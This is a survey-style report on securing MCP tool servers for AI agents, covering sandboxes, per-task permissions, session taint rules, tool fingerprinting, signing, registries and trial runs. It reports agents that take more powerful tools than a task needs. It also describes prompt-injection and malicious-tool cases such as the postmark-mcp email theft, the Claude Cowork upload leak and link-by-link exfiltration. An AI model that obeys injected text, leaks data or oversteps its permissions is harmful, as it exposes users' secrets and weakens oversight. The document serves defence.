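Tokens should also expire quickly. Anyone with a copy of a typical OAuth token can use it, so a token that lasts an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year. The NSA notes that MCP's core specification doesn't require servers to expire or replace tokens. Quick expiry offers less protection against the tool server itself, which can misuse a token as soon as it receives it.

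Withdrawing a token doesn't undo disclosures the tool has already made, and, as Zhou and Zhang explain, it may not cancel a request that a service has already accepted. They also show how separate limits can add up to more than the user authorised. If an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one, the user may end up with two items. The agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

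A narrow credential is also less useful if the server lets unauthorized callers use it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 41% exposed their tools without checking who was calling. It also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers it tested that used OAuth. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many servers check permission once and store the result without tying it to a particular caller. A later caller may then be able to use a permission that the user gave to a different program.

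### Sandboxes and network limits

A local server needs a different kind of limit, because it normally inherits the user's access to files and programs. The NSA recommends running each tool in isolation with the security features built into Windows and Linux, and explicitly denying access to any files or internal networks the tool doesn't need.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits what MCP servers can access. Each server has a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server first runs, the user approves specific folders and addresses. AgentBound then starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that initially has no access to the user's files or secrets. It adds the approved folders and passwords, looks up the IP addresses of the approved websites, and sets a firewall to block all other outgoing connections.

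The researchers tested this with a server that tried to steal an SSH key. Without restrictions, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. With the file blocked as well, it couldn't read the key.

AgentBound was also tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight of the attacks and some forms of a ninth, which combined several methods. For example, a Google Maps server tried to contact a different address from the one in its manifest, and the firewall blocked it. One of the five attacks that got through used a poisoned description with instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments through the attacker's account. The payment tool still contacted a permitted service, so no limit applied.

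Sandboxing added little overhead, with less than half a second of extra start-up time per server and, on average, less than a millisecond per operation. Writing the manifests takes more effort, so the researchers had a language model draft them from each server's code. They report that developers found 80.9% of the drafts correct, but only 21 of the 96 developers they contacted gave a clear verdict. A more informative test compared the drafts with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched exactly for 28 servers, and most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would make a tool fail rather than give it too much access.

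In the drafts, 83.1% of the 296 popular servers in the study needed outgoing network access, and 79.6% needed to read environment settings, which often contain keys. At least 62.7% therefore needed both, and a malicious tool would need little more to steal keys. The limits have to specify which settings a tool can read and which addresses it can contact.

Even a list of specific addresses can leak. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects examples of data theft from AI agents, describes three such failures:

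- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own. Researchers got the agent to upload the user's files there with the attacker's key, so that the files landed in the attacker's account.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce still trusted a domain that it had let expire, and researchers bought it.

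The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic by specific web address and method of access, which is stricter than allowing a whole domain. Such a filter could have stopped the Antigravity leak. In the Cowork case, the filter would have had to check whose account received the files.

### The Postmark case

As in the Cowork leak, the copies stolen in the Postmark theft went through a service that the tool had to use. The table shows how different limits on the malicious package would have changed the effect ceiling. In the table's example, the agent asks the package to send a quarterly summary to Alice.

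| Arrangement | The most the package could do |
|---|---|
| Runs under the user's account and holds a full Postmark key | Send the summary, and any file the user can open, to anyone |
| Runs in a sandbox that allows only Postmark, and holds the key | Send the summary to anyone through Postmark |
| Runs in a sandbox that allows only a trusted proxy, which holds the key and checks recipients | Send to approved recipients, perhaps with altered text, or fail to send |
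| The same, but the proxy also checks the text | Send the correct summary to Alice, or fail to send |

As with the firewall and the adapter, the second arrangement lets the hidden copy through and the third blocks it. The proxy, a small program the user trusts, rejects any recipient who isn't on an approved list. This works even if the monitor doesn't know that the package is malicious.

If the proxy takes its list of approved recipients from the user's original request, it can catch both a dishonest package and an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction to write to an attacker. If it copies the list from the agent's call instead, it will catch only the dishonest package. Zhou and Zhang describe a related design called SUDP, in which the user approves an exact operation and a separate custodian, which holds the credentials, carries it out.

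### Remote services keep what they receive

None of these local limits would have protected the summary from the operator of a remote version of the tool, who would have received it anyway. A remote tool's ceiling for disclosing data has two parts:

```
everything the agent has ever sent it
+ everything that its credentials let it read
```

The amount of data a remote tool holds grows with use. An email tool that handles one harmless message today may hold a year's correspondence a year from now. Keeping the Postmark key on the user's side would prevent the tool's operator from sending other emails, but not from reading the messages the tool receives.

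The surest way to limit what a tool can do is to send it less data. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents a program that intercepts tool calls and removes personal data the tool doesn't need. For instance, a scheduling service may need to know when someone is free but not that they're busy because of a medical appointment. Such a program can't remove data the task requires. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found a similar gap in systems that authorise each call separately, which can't inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination.

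A remote tool can also do harm by returning text that leads the agent to misuse other tools. A ceiling calculated for each tool separately doesn't include this harm.

### Risk across a whole session

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use prompt injection to make the agent collect the private data and send it out.

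The three conditions are dangerous only together. An agent that reads private files but no outside content won't encounter an attacker's instructions, and one that can't communicate externally can't send out what it collects. Willison argues that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions by itself, since it could read public bug reports, read private repositories and publish proposed changes.

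Model Context Protocol therefore describes risk as a property of the session, meaning everything the agent does in one stretch of work, not of any single server. Its March 2026 review quotes a rule suggested by a reader of Willison's newsletter: once a session is tainted, the host should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person to approve it. In the version below, a session is tainted when it contains both private data and untrusted content.

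Suppose a user asks an agent to investigate a public bug report and reply to it. The agent uses four tools:

| Call | Private data in the session? | Untrusted content in the session? | Sends data out? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| `read_private_code` | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| `run_tests`, with no network access | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| `post_comment` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block or ask a person |

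If the bug report told the agent to publish the company's passwords, the rule would stop the last call even if the agent had been fooled. But it would also stop an honest reply, unless the agent posted it before reading the private code, when it had nothing private to reveal.

The rule fails if its list of actions that send data out is incomplete, and some of these actions are easy to overlook. Loading a web page or an image sends its address to the server, and that address can contain stolen text. Anthropic tried to prevent this in Claude's chat product by allowing the model to open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already opened. According to Willison, the researcher Ayush Paul got around this with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links, and also revealed the user's home city and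 employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens this way.

Every call to a remote third-party tool also sends data out, however the tool is labeled. If the host had treated the edited description in the invoice case as untrusted content, the rule would have blocked the theft. But the rule, like the worst-case effect label, would have needed an exception for routine checks of suppliers' bank details.

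The rule offers no protection in the Postmark case if the session contains no hostile text. Willison's conditions describe attacks that outsiders make through content the agent reads, but a malicious tool can leak private data whenever it has access to the data and a way to send it out.

A host is the natural place to enforce the rule because it has the whole conversation. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions, so a gateway can no longer use them to work out which calls belong together. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that servers may now track their work through handles, which are pieces of text that pass through the conversation. If a server accepts a handle without checking who sent it, an attacker who obtains the handle through prompt injection can use it like a password.

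OpenAI's Lockdown Mode addresses the third condition by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. OpenAI began rolling it out to personal accounts in June 2026, recommends it for people at elevated risk, and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

### Permissions for a single task

A blanket rule doesn't distinguish outgoing messages the user wants from those they don't. Several research systems try to infer from the user's request which permissions the task needs, and give the agent only those. By contrast, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the ordinary agent frameworks it audited let developers switch whole tools on or off but didn't check individual calls by default.

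Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. A language model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to that name. If one of the emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because the policy doesn't allow sending email.

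The language model could itself fall for the injected instruction and propose adding that permission. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to test every proposed change:

```
calls allowed by the new policy  ⊆  calls allowed by the old policy
```

If the condition holds, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of changes needed approval.

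Another system, *PRISM*, determines which tools a role needs by removing tools and measuring how much the agent's success rate drops. A third system, described in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), derives a plan from the user's objective and flags calls that don't fit the plan. The table compares their results.

| System | Effect on security | Effect on usefulness |
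|---|---|---|
| Progent, on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, on the ASB benchmark | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little change |
| Plan from the objective | About 93% of successful attacks removed | At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan omitted |
| *PRISM* (2026) | The reach of an attack fell from 100% to 15.9% | 78.2% of tasks succeeded, with 78.3% fewer permissions per role |

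Progent's main results come from a setting in which the system automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't have refused anything, and the protection came from how well the language model wrote the policies. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but Progent assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness.

The benefit also depends on the agent. Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that often obeyed injected instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The test of plans used recorded runs of a similarly vulnerable agent. In the same study, a newer agent with no defence followed the injected instruction in none of 20 runs. Replaying recorded runs also distorts the results, because a live agent might find a way around a blocked call, which could help or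 harm the user.

Task permissions are useful even when the model resists injections, because agents sometimes take more power than they need without any attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. A permission system can also be too generous if it grants whatever the agent's plan requires. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent could write a report from approved records on the user's own machine or send the records to a hosted analysis service. Permission to disclose the records is unnecessary for the task because only the second plan requires it.

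Like effect types, these systems check only what the agent asks for, so Progent would approve the email to Alice in the Postmark case. Most of its failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones, and the researchers doubted that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When Progent runs as a proxy, it can check only calls that go through MCP, so in the Deadbugz case it might also miss the search for SSH keys if the agent used a file tool built into its host. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which avoids this gap for one coding agent by checking its built-in file and command tools. CapScope sets a limit for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository.

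### How people answer permission prompts

Many agent products ask the user whether to allow a call that existing permissions don't cover. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those calls were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but other figures suggest that many people had stopped reading the prompts. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

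Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. Even so, the drop within a session fits what the studies of Android permission warnings found about attention.

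Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. The average success rate was 0.09% with no extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models.

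Auto mode reviews commands much better than a tired person does, but it can't detect hidden effects either. Willison describes a software package whose instructions include downloading model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs steals all the data it can find. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

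### The price of narrow limits

Narrow permissions can make agents less useful. Both the automatic plans and ELBA's data-flow policies interfered with legitimate tasks. Progent did better, partly because it let agents use harmless read-only tools freely and could add permissions during a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

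Whether strict limits are worth the tasks they cause to fail depends on the stakes. Suppose a task is worth 1 and strict limits make 15% of tasks fail, for an average loss of 0.15 per task. With the earlier starting figures, a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 5. Limits that reduce the possible loss to 50 lower the expected loss to 0.25, which clearly justifies the failed tasks. If the possible loss without limits were only 20, the expected loss would be 0.1, and even perfect protection would save less than the failed tasks lose. Strict limits therefore make sense for an agent with access to payroll records, but not for one that looks up train times.

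Developers also need to measure the drawbacks of these limits better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should count wrongly blocked calls and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It also distinguishes several things developers can limit, including which tools the agent can see, which arguments it can use and how much of a result reaches the model. Hiding part of a result may interfere less with a task than removing the tool.

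The other objection is that narrow permissions produce more prompts, which make users careless. Anthropic's experiment supports this, which is a reason to prompt users less often, but limits such as a firewall or a read-only token work without asking anyone. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than unsafe. A host could therefore set firm limits at the start of a task and ask the user only when the agent needs to exceed them.

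Users who feel protected might also become careless and connect tools they would otherwise have avoided. None of these studies measured that effect. It would be most harmful with remote tools, where local limits protect least.

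## Provenance of tools, definitions and data

Limited permissions reduce the harm that a dishonest tool can do. Provenance helps a monitor estimate *p*, the probability of harm, because it shows who is behind a tool and whether the tool has changed since someone approved it. The term covers evidence about code, tool definitions and data, and good evidence about one is little help in judging the others.

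| Subject | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Who built this program, and from what source? | Signed packages, build attestations |
| Tool definition | Who published this text, and has it changed? | Fingerprints, signed definitions |
| Data | Where did this value come from? | Labels that stay with the value |

### Who built the code

A publisher signs a package with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show what the files do.

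A build attestation is a signed statement from the service that built a package, and it identifies the source repository, the exact revision and the build process. Someone who reviews that revision has good reason to believe that the package contains the same code. If Chrome had required attestations, the new owner of The Great Suspender could not easily have released a version that didn't match the public code. Docker keeps a simpler record for its catalogue of MCP servers, which ties each packaged server to a specific revision of its source.

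Users can also pin a version, which means installing one exact release instead of whichever is newest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's guide, recommends pinning packages by a hash of their contents. A hash is a short string computed from a file or text, and even a tiny change to the input produces a different hash. The guide also recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a package from its source and check that the files match.

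Some of a tool's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned. A package's signature can stay valid while one of its dependencies changes, as in Zhu and Wang's payment example. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks and recorded the responses. Seven tools began to respond differently although the pinned server versions were the same, three of them after a reinstallation. A change in an unpinned dependency or an outside service could cause this. Pinning also delays security fixes, so users eventually have to upgrade and review the new version.

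About half of the servers in the official registry are available only remotely and offer no package to pin. As Zhu and Wang note, an unchanged web address doesn't show that the program behind it is the same.

The main exception is remote attestation. The operator runs the server in a protected area of a processor, which measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement. The client compares the measurement with the expected value and refuses to connect if they differ. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this method but warns that it doesn't protect against flaws in the code or some physical attacks. The operator has to offer it, and someone has to review the source code to know what the expected measurement represents. Even then, the reviewed code may pass data to another service that nobody has checked.

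### Fingerprinting a tool definition

A client can detect changes to a tool definition without any help from the server's author. The procedure has five steps:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client puts the definition in a standard form, so that a different order of fields doesn't count as a change.
2. It computes a hash of everything the model will read, including the name, description, schemas and annotations. This hash is the fingerprint.
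3. It stores the fingerprint with the full text and the server's address.
4. Whenever it fetches the definition again, it computes a new fingerprint and compares the two.
5. If they differ, it keeps the new definition away from the agent, shows the user what has changed and asks for approval.

The client needs the stored text for the last step because a hash can show only that something changed. It must compare the fingerprints at every refresh, including mid-session, but it doesn't need to check the server constantly, since text it hasn't fetched can't reach the model. According to *MCP-38*, MCP clients in March 2026 did not alert users when a definition changed.

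The fingerprint also has to cover other text the server supplies. In the Deadbugz case, both the tool definitions and the ready-made prompts changed after the third call, so a client that checked only the definitions could still have passed the hostile prompt to the agent. Fogel recommends that clients require renewed approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

A definition's fingerprint stays the same if only the tool's behaviour changes, so ProbeID fingerprints behaviour as well. It stores a trusted tool's responses to a set of test calls, later repeats a secret random selection of them, and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. In a test with an agent, this reduced the tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. In another test, two altered tools always passed because none of the stored calls triggered the difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge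 that ProbeID also can't detect a tool that leaks data while returning the right response. ProbeID would therefore have missed the Postmark theft.

### Signed definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The tool's provider signs the whole definition, including the permissions it needs. The client verifies the signature, then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

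| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| Same version, same hash | Continues |
| Same version, different hash | Records possible tampering and asks the user |
| New version | Asks the user |
| Older version | Follows a policy to allow, warn or block |

A signature on a tool definition shows which provider approved the text, which a client's own fingerprint can't do. An attacker who takes over a server but doesn't have the provider's private key can't publish a new definition that passes the signature check. However, a dishonest provider can sign a poisoned definition, which will then pass the check.

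ETDI protects a tool's code less well than its definition. The paper gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts uploading the user's financial documents while still labeled version 1.0. If the developer left the definition unchanged, its hash and signature would stay valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's interface with its backend, but the developer could add the uploads without changing that interface. The paper provides demonstration code but reports no tests of how well the system works.

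### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the names they use. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that begin with `io.github.` and their username. To publish under an organisation's name, they must be one of its owners. A company can instead use its web domain if it proves control by adding a DNS record or placing a file on its website.

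These checks make it harder to impersonate a company, if users read the full name. Someone who copied Postmark's server could have registered the copy under his own GitHub name, but not under Postmark's domain. The registry would have verified who he was but not checked his code. Model Context Protocol explains that the registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings.

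The registry also checks that a publisher controls the package in a listing. An npm package, for instance, must contain the server's registered name. Servers can also be distributed as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* reports that before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped the check for these images if the site hosting them was limiting requests, so a publisher could list an image that belonged to someone else. The registry is still a preview version.

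The registry doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found none in the registry's 72,606 version records, so a client has to keep its own copy of a server's definitions to check whether they have changed.

### How often servers and definitions change

Kraishan compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. More worrying for users of remote servers, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify existing clients. Kraishan recommends that clients remember the host and alert the user if it changes.

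The 51.1% figure excludes the majority of servers, which had published only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers in the registry, the figure is about 21%.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tracked the registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers' entries had changed, though few of the descriptions had. Three-quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. New servers' entries changed most often. Among servers followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

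Agents read a server's tool definitions, which are much longer than its registry description, a summary of at most 100 characters. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring changes in those definitions. It examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers published on npm, an average of 18 versions each. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been removed. These shares can't be converted into a monthly rate because the servers' histories vary in length, but they show that a user who keeps a server for many releases should expect its tools to change.

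### How much work re-approval would create

The registry data allow a rough estimate of review time. Suppose an organisation has approved 200 servers and each change to a server requires one ten-minute review. The table uses three rates from the 89-day study.

| Change that triggers a review | Changes per 1,000 servers per day | Reviews per month | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry description | 2.0 | 12 | 2 |
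| Any part of the entry, for servers about ten weeks old | 6.9 | 41 | 7 |
| Any part of the entry, for all servers | 14.7 | 88 | 15 |

The true number of definition changes could be lower, because a new release may leave every tool definition unchanged, or higher, because the operator of a remote server can rewrite definitions without updating the registry. But even the highest figure is a manageable amount of work for an organisation with 200 servers. If its servers were typical, about ten would cause more than half of the reviews, so the organisation could save a lot of time by replacing them.

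The more serious objection is that reviewers who see frequent harmless changes will get used to clicking "approve". The Coalition for Secure AI lists this kind of fatigue as a threat, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that repeated approval requests could make their system hard to use, but neither measured the effect. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. At the highest rate in the table, someone with ten servers would receive 50 requests about definitions in about eleven months, so fatigue should build up more slowly than it does with prompts for individual calls.

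A security team that handles 88 reviews a month would have a different problem. Almost every change it saw would be harmless, and people are poor at staying alert for something they rarely see. If, for illustration, one change in 10,000 were hostile, the team would encounter one about every nine years. Hostile definitions seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious tool poisoning in the code of 14,353 servers, though it would have missed disguised instructions.

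The client can reduce the pressure to approve a new definition without reading it by giving the agent the old, approved one until the review is done. Work can often continue in the meantime. Liu and colleagues found that edited descriptions, new tools and new optional arguments were among the most common changes, and a call written for the old definition will usually still work after any of these. A hostile description would not reach the agent unless someone approved it. The main risk is that the old description may no longer match what the tool does, so the client should not delay reviews indefinitely.

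A language model could also examine each change first and refer only suspicious ones to a person. A new argument for financial data deserves more attention than a spelling correction. The model may miss cleverly worded attacks, but unlike a person, it doesn't become less careful after reviewing many harmless changes.

Reviewing changes has benefits beyond security. When Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to servers, GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. An organisation that relies on a tool may want to know about even non-malicious changes before its agents start making mistakes.

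### Where a piece of data came from

Even if a tool and its definition are unchanged, the agent may read data from an attacker. Data labels record where each value came from and who may receive it. The software around the model keeps the labels, so an attacker can't bypass them just by injecting an instruction to ignore them.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is an influential early design. One model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program, attaches labels to every value and checks them before each tool call. When the program combines two values, *a* and *b*, the result inherits the restrictions of both:

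```
sources of the result  =  sources of a  ∪  sources of b
allowed readers        =  readers of a  ∩  readers of b
```

A summary of two files can therefore go only to people who may read both.

Take the earlier example in which a document contains an injected instruction to send Bob a copy of an email to Alice. If the email contains a financial summary, the values might have these labels:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
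|---|---|---|
| Alice's address | Company directory | Company staff |
| Financial summary | Company accounts | The user and Alice |
| Bob's address | Outside document | Anyone |

The rule for sending email could require that the recipient's address come from the user or the directory, and that the recipient be allowed to read the content. An email to Alice meets both requirements, and an email to Bob meets neither. The rule would block the email to Bob even if the document misled the agent.

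FIDES, which Microsoft researchers also introduced in 2025, applies similar labels to an agent that chooses each step as it goes. It can store an untrusted result in a variable that the main model doesn't read. If the agent needs something from that text, a separate model can extract it in a restricted form, such as a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

Later tests suggest that labels help but don't remove the problem. With FIDES-style labels, the average success rate of Li and colleagues' A2M attacks on GLM-4.6 fell from 74% to 18%, although the agent still usually called the malicious tool. Labels can also block legitimate work, as in the comparison with ELBA, where CaMeL had a low completion rate.

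A label's reliability depends on who attached it. A host can accurately record which server returned a result, even if the server is untrustworthy. But if the server labels the text as its own staff's work, the host has no independent evidence that this is true. As with tool annotations, the host can accept a label that adds a restriction but needs other evidence before accepting one that removes a restriction.

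### How the checks handle the three hard cases

| Check | Postmark case | Deadbugz case | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Valid for the malicious version too | Valid if the attacker signs the new text | Valid if the developer signs the new text |
| Pinned package version | Keeps the clean code until the user upgrades | Nothing to pin on the remote server | Nothing to pin |
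| Fingerprint of all text the agent reads | No change to detect | Detects the new text | Detects the new description |
| Data labels | Allow the email to Alice | Can stop the agent from sending out keys | Can stop the agent from sending the invoices |

A pin would have helped Postmark users who had installed a clean version, but only until they upgraded. With a build attestation, the developer would have had to expose the added line in the source code, where a reviewer might have found it. Data labels would have made no difference, because the agent sent permitted content to a permitted recipient. The tool made its copy after the host had checked the labels, and servers are not required to preserve them.

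In the Deadbugz and invoice cases, a fingerprint check would have flagged the new text as soon as the client fetched it, but someone would still have had to read the change and reject it. The manager in the invoice case might have approved the edited description as easily as the original server.

Neither a pin nor a fingerprint shows that the first version was not malicious. Anyone who first installed the Postmark tool at version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious code. If the Deadbugz server had presented its hostile text at the first connection and the user had approved it, the client would have stored the fingerprint of the poisoned definition as trusted.

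## Testing, watching and delaying effects

Signatures and fingerprints can show that a tool is the one somebody approved, but not what it does when it runs. Users can learn that by testing the tool beforehand, watching it run, or holding back its effects until someone has checked them. All three methods require access to the place where the effects happen, which users have for a local server but usually not for a remote one.

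### Trial runs with dummy data

In a trial run, a tester uses the tool in a sandbox with fake data and a dummy account. To test an email tool, the tester could replace Postmark's service with an imitation that accepts messages without delivering them, then ask the tool to email an invented person. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` added a second recipient to every message, so one such test would have exposed it.

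Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, used planted secrets to find local servers that an attacker could trick into reading the wrong files. They estimated which files each tool needed, put a dummy password file outside that area, and ran the tool three times:

1. Without a sandbox, they gave the tool a hostile argument, such as a path to the dummy file. The attack succeeded if the file's contents appeared in the reply.
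2. In a sandbox that allowed only the files the tool needed, they gave it an ordinary argument, which had to work.
3. In the same sandbox, they repeated the hostile argument, which had to fail.

The first run shows that the flaw is real, the second that the limits don't break the tool, and the third that the limits stop the attack. The researchers confirmed 150 flaws this way. They also used the procedure on Anthropic's Git server, where a tool for adding files to a project accepted files from anywhere on the computer. The tool's reply did not reveal the secret in the added file, but a second tool, which shows pending changes, then displayed it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

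The study looked for honest developers' mistakes, mostly secrets that came back in a reply. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss effects that never appear in a reply, as in the Postmark case. They catalogued 21,097 servers but tried to start only 7,222, and they left out all hosted services.

As the Git example shows, testing tools one at a time can miss harm that arises from combining them, and testers can't try every combination of an agent's tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examined 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Researchers checked 150 of these by hand and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. In one demonstration, a chain of browsing, clicking and uploading disclosed a private file. In another, one tool wrote a program and a second ran it.

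Sandbox runs can catch what code checkers miss. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code checker flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. The sandbox runs gave high risk scores to JavaScript servers the checker had missed, including one that would run any code it received.

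### Recording connections and comparing state

The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) records the web requests that a tool server sends to outside services, including the parameters. In the Postmark case, a list of the web addresses contacted would have missed the extra recipient, which would have been visible in the contents of a request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a tester has to set up the sandbox to read requests before they are encrypted or to decrypt them.

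Changes to files and databases need a different check. The tester records the state of the system before and after a call and compares the two. Huang and colleagues give the example of `mcp-architect`, a server that uses a project's ID to decide where to store its files but doesn't check the ID. When given a hostile ID, it wrote a file outside its storage folder. The reply contained no stolen data, so only the state of the disk revealed the problem.

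State comparison can't detect copying, because reading a file normally leaves it unchanged, so a tester needs both kinds of record. Users of a remote tool can sometimes compare the state of their own accounts, such as by checking a calendar after a scheduling service has edited it, but they can't inspect the operator's machines.

### ToolGuardian

Someone still has to decide what to do about the observations. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that gathers evidence about a tool at four levels and then applies a separate policy to that evidence.

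| Level | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool's description and documentation | Anything the author leaves out |
| System calls | The tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection | The purpose of the connection |
| Observed effects | What the tool does in a trial run with imitation services | Code that the trial doesn't trigger |
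| Source code | Everything the code could do | Whether the code ever runs |

ToolGuardian compares the description with the observed effects and records each mismatch as a fact. If a tool `T` contacts the network without saying so, the record might include:

```
capability(T, network_access)
effect_mismatch(T, undeclared_network_access)
```

The policy consists of logical rules, such as "reject any tool that can both run commands and use the network". A solver applies them and decides whether to admit the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or reject it. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule was responsible. Keeping the facts separate from the verdict makes sense because most mismatches seem to come from carelessness, and an organisation may not want to reject every tool that has one.

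The researchers tested the system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They made the malicious tools by adding harmful code to real open-source tools and leaving the descriptions unchanged. Each row in the table adds one kind of evidence to those used in the row above.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
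| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the policy rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, as might be expected given that the malicious tools had copied their descriptions. With system calls added, it accepted all the harmless tools but caught no more malicious ones. Adding observed effects let it catch a sixth malicious tool and gave the best overall result, with 14 of 16 tools classified correctly (an F1 score of 0.86). Adding source code let it catch a seventh, but also led it to reject two legitimate tools with powerful functions.

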